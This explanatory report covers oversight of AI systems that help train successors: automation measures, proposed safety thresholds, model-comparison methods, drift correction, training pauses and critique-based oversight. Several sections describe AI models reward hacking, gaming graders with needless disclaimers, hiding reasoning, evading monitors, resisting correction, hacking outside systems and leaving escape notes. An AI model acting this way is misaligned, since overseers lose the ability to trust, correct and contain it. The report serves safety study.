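# Keeping oversight over AI systems that train and improve other AI systems

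## How AI systems build other AI systems, and the minimum safeguards proposed

AI companies now use their existing models to help build new ones. The existing models write much of the software that trains a new model, produce or select part of the text it learns from, grade its practice answers, and run experiments to find which training methods work better. People still set the goals and approve the results, but they do less and less of the work in between. A mistake or bad tendency in one model can therefore pass into the next, while fewer people know in detail how the new model was made.

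Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems carry out the next improvement. One pass, from an existing model to a changed model or a successor, is called a training round. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the end point of this process: a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has not reached that point. The broader process, in which people still take part, is well under way.

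Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It matters more when a system helps make its successor, because small unintended changes can add up over several training rounds, a process researchers call drift. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge well on their own, usually with help from other AI systems.

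### The ways one model shapes another

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, gathered company staff, academics and officials to discuss how much AI research is done by AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. AI helped most obviously with coding. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

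Models also help train and evaluate other models, which shapes the next model more directly. Typically, the model in training produces several answers to a question and a second model scores them. The training software then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the second model wrongly rewards something, the first model learns to produce it. According to Toner and colleagues, companies use AI judges at very large scale to filter training data, train for safety and grade solutions. An employee of one leading company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to make around a thousand training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. He could not have made nearly as many by himself.

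Other systems, called AI research agents, do research or engineering tasks with some autonomy. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results are useful mainly for comparing models, because the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup.

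*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers by what the system improves and how closely people stay involved. Nearly all the papers study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a test suite or a proof checker, while people audit the outcome and decide on deployment. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard. Self-training works where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, and gets worse where they cannot. The proportions are rough because a single annotator sorted the papers, and the survey covers practice inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish.

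### How much of the work AI now does

Most of the figures on how AI systems build other AI systems come from Anthropic and describe its own work. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

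In September 2026 Anthropic added a measure of how much of the work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how staff went through internal records, including Slack messages, and rated tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4 the AI "leads", a strong word for completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks under close direction, and none had reached AL5. The index does not measure how much faster the research goes.

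Early that month, OpenAI claimed that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

Outside estimates are lower and more hedged. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate from the code figures how much more each Anthropic researcher gets done, using a production function, an economist's equation relating inputs to output. One version, which assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, gives a gain of 2.33 to 2.66 times. METR lists reasons this could be too high. AI code may be more than twice as verbose as human code for the same function. Much of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also produce code that doesn't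 help the research because they enjoy making it. Anthropic's internal data could settle some of these questions.

Making each researcher more productive also does not speed up overall progress by the same amount, because experiments need computing power as well as people, and faster coding does not supply more chips. Anthropic's system card for Mythos (the technical document released with the model) puts the gain to the company's research and development as a whole "well short of" twofold, which METR regards as consistent with its own higher figure for the gain per researcher. If AI were already speeding up AI progress sharply, one would expect capability scores to rise faster. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found mixed evidence of this. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent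 benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

### The bare minimum proposal

In March 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, met in Beijing. They called for a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or another AI system unless people have expressly approved the step and taken part in it. They did not say what counts as approval, so it is unclear whether an engineer who only skims a thousand lines of machine-written code before merging them has given it.

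*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions. Its authors work at American, Chinese and Canadian institutions, among others. The paper reports that the group reached general agreement on how the risks might arise, on two thresholds, and on four recommendations that developers should meet before the thresholds are reached. These conclusions rest on expert judgement, not experiments.

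A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". This means the company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its internal software research and development than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Software research and development includes running machine-learning experiments, building infrastructure and doing security engineering.

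An agent with goals its developers did not intend might sabotage safety work to hide those goals. It could plant harmful content in the large volumes of training data it generates, falsify the results of a safety experiment or put bugs in the code. If its job is to judge another model's behaviour, it could fail to report what it finds. To guard against this, Recommendation One is that developers "thoroughly understand the safety-critical details" of how they train, test and assure their systems, even as agents take over the work. In practice, that means inspecting training data and checking experimental code for signs of tampering.

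The other danger is an unauthorised internal deployment, in which agents use the company's computers for purposes nobody approved. An agent might use computing time meant for an experiment to research ways of evading monitors, or compromise the servers so that staff no longer know what code is running on them. The authors compare this with Stuxnet, the malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. The safeguards in Recommendation Two are therefore tools that detect gross misuse of computing power, limits on how much each experiment may use, and a plan for restricting or shutting down agents that behave suspiciously.

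These were hypotheticals in 2025 and are somewhat less so now. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fist and colleagues mention a report that an OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking ability, left instructions for future models on how to escape containment, though they add that the location and contents of those notes remain unclear. Neither case involved an agent corrupting its successor, but both make it harder to dismiss the threat behind Recommendation Two as science fiction.

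The second threshold is the point at which agents can "dramatically accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities". Clymer and colleagues define it by four conditions that must hold together:

- Agents can improve AI systems quickly, for example within a year.
- The improved systems could disrupt key government institutions or cause destruction on the scale of tens of millions of deaths.
- Getting there takes less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training at the time.
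- It takes no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills can give.

The third condition allows more compute than its label, "little compute", suggests, since 100 times the compute of a leading training run is an enormous amount. The paper describes two ways agents might cross the threshold. They might improve the algorithms that make them good at improving algorithms, or they might generate training data, learn from it and then generate better data. The paper calls both routes speculative and says the threshold may never be crossed.

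If it is, they expect safety measures and governments to fall behind. Recommendation Three is that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows through AI-accelerated research, including risks seen in models that only the company's own staff use. Governments might test such models continuously, interview technical staff and acquire new legal powers to step in quickly. The authors also fear that dangerous capabilities will spread, because a stolen or escaped model could keep improving outside its developer's control. Recommendation Four is for security strong enough to stop AI systems from copying themselves out and to withstand well-funded attackers and insiders. This would take years of work and go far beyond what leading companies did in 2025. The authors admit that wider access to AI can also strengthen defences and spread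 power more evenly, but they favour caution until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

### Has anyone crossed the first threshold?

The definition requires two numbers, the loss from giving up the agents and the loss from laying off half the staff. None of the 2026 figures above measures the loss from layoffs. The closest is a thought experiment in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The blog post suggests that, on one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one without the AI in which every technical employee magically worked four hours for each hour they work now. The title suggests doubt that the gain is that large.

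That trade can roughly stand in for the missing number. Suppose AI multiplies the staff's effective labour by $u$. Giving up the agents would then divide the company's effective labour by $u$, while laying off half the staff would divide it by about 2. As long as more labour means more progress, giving up the agents is the bigger loss whenever $u$ is above 2. Staff estimated $u$ at 4 in the poll, and METR calculated 2.33 to 2.66, before accounting for doubts about verbose and low-value code. Anthropic passed the threshold comfortably by the staff's estimate but only narrowly by METR's, which a modest correction for padding would bring below it.

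Anthropic's "well short of" twofold refers to overall progress, so it does not show that the threshold has not been reached. Overall progress would fall by less than half if half the staff left, because the computers would still be there. If progress grew with the square root of labour, for example, losing half the staff would cut it by about 29%, and agents that raised it by a factor of only 1.41 would be enough to reach the threshold. The square root is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real relationship. The loss could also be smaller if the remaining staff each directed more agents, or larger if the people who left took irreplaceable knowledge with them.

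Anthropic was probably close to the first threshold by mid-2026 and may well have passed it, but the public numbers are not enough to be sure. The company could help by also asking its staff the second question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more rigorous approach, using trials that compare people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. It judges such trials moderately feasible but expensive, because skilled participants cost a lot.

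Clymer and colleagues expected the threshold to be easier to see coming. They thought rising automation was "unlikely to catch developers off guard", and they suggested tracking the volume of AI-written code, the length of the tasks agents can do and what technical staff say about the agents' usefulness. The volume of AI-written code has the problems METR lists. METR (2026) also found problems with relying on staff opinion when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, given its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but on other grounds, including its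 own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Task length has held up better as an indicator. In 2025 the workshop paper projected that agents might handle week-long software tasks by early 2027. By 2026 METR had measured Mythos Preview's task length at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. But that figure is for tasks the model completes half the time, and a company that relied on agents for safety work would want a much higher success rate.

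### What the safeguards ask of people

Even a clear measurement would not oblige anyone to act. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". That wording was probably necessary for 20 people from rival institutions and countries to agree, but it leaves each company to decide whether it has reached a threshold and what to do then. Clymer and colleagues also wrote that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. A company that began when the paper appeared in April 2025 would be ready around the spring of 2027, which may be a year too late for the first threshold, based on METR's estimate.

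In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In response, Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington policy institute, propose that officials specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what level. Once a company exceeded that level, incentives would steer its computing power and staff towards safety research or towards putting existing capabilities to use. This is still a proposal, and whoever set the levels would have to rely on the same poor measurements.

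Recommendation One calls for developers to "fully understand" the facts of how their models are made, not just know them. A more basic problem with this is that agents produce work faster than people can read it. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. In an internal discussion that the company published, one employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

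Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They focus on the gap between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap because agents leave extensive logs, can be monitored constantly in ways people would not tolerate, and free researchers to spend time on checking. But it can also widen the gap, because it increases the volume of work that needs review, and people who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge of it that lets them spot errors. A company can also use the time saved to build stronger models. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on which effect is larger.

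According to monitoring figures Anthropic published in September, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Raj reports that every action passed through an automatic monitor before execution, and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000 in a month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. This is much of what Recommendation Two calls for. The figures do not show how many bad actions got through. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company test this by instructing an agent to sabotage a mock research project and counting how often the oversight system catches it.

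Recommendation One covers only "safety-critical" details, meaning training processes, the design of safeguards and the experiments that assess risk. This limit helps because nobody has to read everything, but someone must decide which details are critical, and a bug planted in ordinary infrastructure code can spoil a safety experiment that runs on it.

Developers could have AI systems do the reading, but Clymer and colleagues would let them leave the weighing of safety evidence to AI systems only where they have "a compelling justification for the trustworthiness of those systems". They would also require monitoring to withstand deliberate subversion by the agents unless strong evidence shows that the agents are trustworthy. The exception for trustworthy AI reviewers is reasonable, but people still have to judge the justification for trusting the first reviewer without relying on that reviewer.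 Clymer and colleagues point to safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but don't say what would make one compelling.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a good result for bugs that skilled engineers had missed, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them, and these were presumably mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

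### Who has to be told about internal models

When the workshop paper appeared, the American and British government institutes that test AI models tested them only before public release. Clymer and colleagues wrote that neither institute had any way to track systems that a company used internally for research. This gap matters because companies often use new models for research before releasing them.

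Legislators have since begun to require some transparency. Toner and colleagues observed in January 2026 that the early transparency mandates "do not focus on indicators of progress in AI R&D automation", and that outsiders depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In August, Fist and colleagues were still asking Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, as well as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These statements suggest that by the summer of 2026 the United States had no dedicated federal rule implementing Recommendation Three, which concerns rapid disclosure of catastrophic risks found inside a company, though they don't rule out that a provision in some existing law covers models used internally.

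Company policies more readily identify the risk of autonomous AI improvement than prescribe safeguards against it. The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had published by early 2025 all list it among the risks to manage, as Clymer and colleagues note. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". Recognising such a risk does not by itself commit a company to understanding every safety-critical detail of an automated process, or to informing a government when something goes wrong in it.

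Most public information about internal use of AI in 2026 comes from what Anthropic has chosen to publish. The company says it will keep releasing its automation figures. It also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary. Chan and colleagues instead propose that governments set up confidential reporting, so that companies could share commercially sensitive figures, such as how often agents tried to subvert real research, without revealing them to competitors.

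## Measuring and correcting drift from one model to the next

Researchers have proposed comparing every new model with the one before it and correcting whatever changed by accident. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler set out a research agenda for this in *Supervising AIs Improving AIs* (2023). They reasoned that developers will use their most capable model to help train the next one, so a flaw in one model can grow with each new model.

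### Is data still the bigger risk?

The agenda distinguishes algorithmic improvements, which change the network's design or the training procedure, from data-driven improvements, which change what the model learns from. It tentatively judges the data-driven kind to be riskier. It argues that a model gets most of its behaviour from its data, and that a different network design is unlikely to make it more biased or hostile. A new design would also probably still respond to existing alignment training, perhaps after some annoying adjustments. In 2023, AI systems could already do simple data work but were far from human level at AI research.

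The point about AI research is out of date now that agents write training code and make it run faster. The claim that behaviour comes mostly from data holds up better, but training code can't be neatly separated from data. It includes the filters that pick the data, the graders that score answers and the simulated tasks a model practises on. An error in any of them affects what the model learns, much as bad data would.

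Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fault of this kind. Misconfigured software caused a fraction of training runs to reward or penalise the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The company traced the wider problems to code that had accumulated over time, and it doesn't say whether agents wrote any of it. Nobody had changed the network's design or added a bad dataset. The agenda's ranking probably still holds for network design, but code that controls what a model sees and is rewarded for now needs the same scrutiny as data.

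### How small faults grow

Pope and his co-authors illustrate bias amplification with an imagined model that cleans its own training texts by deleting those it finds factually implausible. If the model is slightly prejudiced against some group, it will find hostile texts about them a little more plausible and favourable ones a little less, so the cleaned collection will be more hostile than the original. The next model learns a stronger prejudice from that collection and does the next round of cleaning. The same loop can amplify any mild preference, such as one for a style of writing. Pope and his co-authors thought it might explain why ChatGPT 3.5 had settled on a single style of poetry.

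Semantic drift means that a model's words stop meaning what they used to. The agenda gives the example of a model trained with rewards to solve maths problems and show its working. Its final answers became more accurate while its working contained more mistakes, so reading the working reveals less about how the model reached its answer. GPT-4 showed a related fault when a user asked for a picture made of typed characters that was beyond its ability. It produced an abstract shape and described it as the picture the user had wanted. A coding model with the same fault might call a program secure only because someone had asked for secure code.

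Value drift is a change in what the model pursues. Anthropic deliberately produced an extreme case by training a large Claude model on 80 real practice tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the intended task. In simulations afterwards, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the same model before this training nor any of several public Claude models behaved as badly.

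That experiment covered only one round of training, and the bias example is hypothetical. The main risk described in the agenda, compounding over many training rounds, is still a prediction.

### Comparing two models

Developers usually look for unwanted changes with fixed tests, such as a set of prompts that measures how often a model produces abuse. These tests find only what somebody thought to test for. The 2023 agenda proposed a more open search, in which researchers would sample many texts from the old and new models, mix them and have software group them by meaning. Another model would label each group, and the researchers would check what share of it came from the old model and what share from the new one. If the new model had written 90% of a group labelled "positive statements about geese", training might have made it more likely to write positively about geese.

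The paper lists several ways this can go wrong. The label might not fit the texts. The new model might also have written 90% of the negative statements about geese, which were put in a separate group, in which case it only writes about geese more often. Grouping software often sorts texts by trivial quirks of phrasing, and it tends to put praise and criticism of the same thing together.

A later version of the method, from *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), groups the prompts instead. Both models answer the same prompts, and a language model looks at about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference in plain English. A second language model then scores how well fresh answers fit the description, without knowing which model wrote them. A difference counts only if the scores separate the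 two models better than chance, after a correction for testing many descriptions at once. This mostly solves the problem of bad labels, because a label that doesn't fit won't predict which model wrote an answer.

To check the method, the researchers told a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and ran the comparison four times for each. The method found the persona every time. A run counted as a success if at least one of 35 unrelated groups of prompts revealed the persona, and on average 65% of them did. This was a fairly easy test, since telling a model to play a character probably changes it more than most accidental drift would.

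To test the method on real changes, the researchers made ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Standard yes-or-no personality questions showed almost no effect. The new method showed that the edited model kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the USSR off topic, probably because some of the edits concerned such places. The edited model also endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception more often, which nobody had intended. The method found no differences on personality prompts in a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, which suggests that it doesn't simply invent them. Each proposed difference cost about nine cents to generate and test, so cost shouldn't prevent checks between training rounds.

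Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested similar methods independently. They found undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer one, for example, put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. But when they tried a version of Google's Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was female, both methods missed this and reported that the answers had become shorter and worse. The methods read only the model's answers, and the assumption almost never showed there. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, and they don't consider these methods ready to serve as a safety audit on their own.

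I would give that failure more weight than the successes, because a hidden assumption is more like the problems a safety team worries about than a habit of using tables is.

### Drift as a control problem

A developer that finds an unwanted change still has to correct it. Some alignment researchers argue that keeping a self-improving system aligned is a problem of feedback control, the branch of engineering used to design thermostats and autopilots. Rockets reach Mars because they measure their course and correct it. If space agencies instead launched them at exactly the right angle and never steered, small errors in thrust would grow into a miss of millions of kilometres, and people might conclude that nobody could ever get there.

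On this view, loading perfect values into the first model and hoping that they survive is the same mistake. The first model only has to start close enough to the target for corrections to work. Developers need a target from which to measure deviations, sensors such as behavioural tests and tools for inspecting a model's internals, and actuators, such as further training, that reliably push the model in a known direction. They don't need an exact theory of how self-improvement changes values, just as a thermostat doesn't need a model of the air currents in a room. Delay is dangerous, because a correction based on old readings can make things worse. Unlike a rocket engineer, a developer can pause after each training round, take readings and correct the model before continuing.

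An illustration with invented numbers shows how these parts interact. Let $d_t$ be the drift after round $t$, starting at 0.01 and growing by 20% a round:

$$d_{t+1} = 1.2\,d_t$$

After 20 rounds the drift is $0.01 \times 1.2^{20}$, or about 0.38. Halving the initial drift delays reaching that level by only a little under four rounds.

Now suppose that the developer pauses after each round and applies a correction of 1.2 times the measured drift. The next value is $1.2\,d_t - 1.2\,d_t = 0$, so the drift disappears at once. If the developer doesn't pause and has to use the reading from one round earlier, the equation becomes

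$$d_{t+1} = 1.2\,d_t - 1.2\,d_{t-1}$$

The correction now pushes the model past the target, and the next corrections push it too far back. The swings grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1.2}$, or about 10% a round. A gentler correction works much better with the delay, as the last column shows. Negative numbers mean the model has overshot.

| Round | No correction | 1.2 times the drift, one round late | 0.36 times the drift, one round late |
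|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.021 | −0.017 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.062 | −0.030 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.383 | 0.068 | 0.000 |

The sensor can also miss part of the drift. Without delay, a correction of 1.2 times the reading still shrinks the drift as long as the sensor picks up more than a sixth of it. But if no sensor measures the drift, it reaches 0.38, the same as with no correction. Gemma's unstated assumption about its users would be unmeasured drift of this kind for any developer that read only the model's answers.

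### Does the rocket comparison hold?

Unlike a rocket, an AI system might try to mislead the sensors used to correct its course, for example by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. Supporters of feedback control reply that a well-aligned model would want to stay aligned, so it should accept being paused and help with the corrections, or at least not resist them. That is plausible while the drift is small. But once a model has drifted far enough to prefer its new values, wanting to preserve them would give it a reason to resist correction when its developer most needed its help.

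Critics add that they worry less about small errors growing over time than about the possibility that the first model already has the wrong goals and cooperates only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting. The sensors would then detect little drift until the model was strong enough to stop cooperating. Feedback control can't deal with this well unless the sensors can measure goals that don't yet affect behaviour.

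Correcting drift also requires a target, and a model's values are harder to specify than a rocket's destination. People disagree about what values a model should have, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how far a model is from them. One critic argued that developers who had such a measure could simply train the model towards it and forget about control theory. This slightly overstates the case, since developers would still have to measure and retrain after every round, which is feedback, but the critic is right that the difficulty lies in measurement. Training against an imperfect measure also teaches a model to satisfy the measure, which can make the measure unreliable. Anthropic had to allow for this in 2026 when it added a new monitor to its training tasks, and it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

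Another objection is that drift may not be smooth. My illustration assumes a steady 20% a round, but a model that gains a new ability might change abruptly, and corrections that had worked for ten rounds could fail in the eleventh. The feedback argument is a good reason to think that developers don't need perfect values at the start, but a much weaker reason to think that they can build the sensors.

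### An experiment without retraining

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to monitor and limit drift during what they call recursive self-improvement. In experiments published in March, they had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work on 189 tasks in coding, maths and truthful question answering, with up to 20 improvement cycles per task. After each cycle, software computed a Goal Drift Index:

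$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

Each $\Delta$ measures how far the answers have moved from the starting point. The distribution term covers the spread of recent answers, and the structure term covers features such as length and layout. The researchers set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using just 18 tasks, with three cycles each.

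SAHOO appears to measure drift between successive drafts of an answer, which may behave quite differently from drift between successive models. Its appendix describes each "improved model" as the result of a prompt containing feedback on the last answer, which suggests that no model was retrained.

Scores rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in maths and 3.8% in truthfulness, while the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. But the procedure stopped work on a task whenever the index crossed 0.44, which partly explains why the averages stayed below that threshold. The experiment also had no comparison group without the safeguards. The index does not reliably distinguish drift from improvement, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one also changes the answer's meaning. In the truthfulness tasks, the average index stayed below the threshold even though the model broke the rules 170 times,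 more than half of them by making things up.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Its count of 173 out of 189 tasks matches the higher figure. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that an index of distance from the starting model can't show whether that model was already misaligned.

None of the experiments above properly tests feedback control. Such a test would retrain a model over many rounds, with and without corrections, and then check the results with measurements that were not used to make the corrections.

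### What pausing has looked like

The closest thing to a working feedback loop in 2026 was small. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code during training, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding too many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Within days, Anthropic went back to a saved version from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, then changed the practice tasks and resumed.

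By spring, Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the software and the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults such as reward hacking and let them back only after they were repaired. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

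The summer pauses followed actual harm by Claude models, which had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic reported on July 30. The company paused the riskier practice tasks for unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

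OpenAI had paused first, after the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it says it restarted on August 28 under new safety and security requirements.

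OpenAI used the time partly to shorten the delay between a warning and a response. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

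Apart from the February rollback, the companies mostly stopped because their checks had fallen behind or failed, and they used the time to build better ones. The feedback argument calls instead for routine pauses after each training round. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. Anthropic had once committed to pausing if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company weakened that commitment in February, the same month it threw away the three days of training.

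## Judging work that people cannot check unaided

Comparing models and pausing to correct them only helps if somebody can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as the models improve. A reviewer who could not have written a proof or training code may not be able to check it either. Two proposals from 2025 try to make the reviewer's job manageable. One has people judge criticism of the work instead of the work itself. The other changes the rules of debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, to allow for the judge's mistakes.

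### Criticising the critics

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, reasoned that checking a critique should likewise be easier than writing one, and proposed that this holds at every further level of critique. They suggested that people could then judge a critique of a critique, or a critique of that, even when they could not check the original answer, much as managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments without going through all the details.

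The instructions to judges include an example reading question about traditional crafts. It asks which of four options does not reflect the value of passing these crafts on. Option A is farm tools such as ploughs, and option B is medical pottery and bamboo utensils.

1. Two people answer. One picks A, arguing that the option is about using tools and not about craft. The other picks B, because the passage mentions pottery for the kitchen and not for medicine.
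2. Two critics read both answers. One points out that the first answer's own quotation describes the tools as bearing the marks of handicraft, which counts against A, and chooses B.
3. A judge reads the answers and both critiques. The judge agrees that the pottery settles the matter for B, but finds one critic's case against A weak, because marks of handicraft need not have anything to do with traditional crafts.
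4. At the next order, another judge would compare two verdicts like this one, decide whether the weakness matters and give a final answer.

Nobody in the chain has to take a side, so the critics can agree with each other and a judge can reject everything that came before. Because every judge also sees the original question and all the earlier material, the experiments can't show how well people would do if they couldn't follow the original work at all.

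### Where the gain disappears

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Accuracy rose with each order of critique, but so did the effort behind each verdict. A critique of a critique takes about five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and a final judgement. To compare accuracy at similar effort, the researchers also took majority votes among five answers, and among three critiques of the same two answers. The table shows the percentage correct.

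| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

A critique of a critique scored between 1.6 and 8.8 points higher than a vote of five answers, so criticism does seem to help more than extra answers. But it added little to a vote among critiques. Its margin over that vote was between two and three questions in maths, nearly two in figure reasoning and less than one elsewhere, with each question worth about 1.6 points.

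The researchers tried the next order on two tasks. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in maths, again no more than three questions ahead of the best vote for the same effort. The time people took is better evidence that judging gets easier. In English, they needed an average of 18.4 minutes to answer a question and 14.2 minutes to judge at the highest order, and they were more confident of the result.

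To test how well people judge AI work, Wen and colleagues chose harder questions, on which two Qwen models did better than the same 32 people. The models wrote the answers and the lower-order critiques, and a person gave the final verdict.

| Task and model | AI's answer | Person's answer | Person's critique | Critique of critique | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
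| Maths, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

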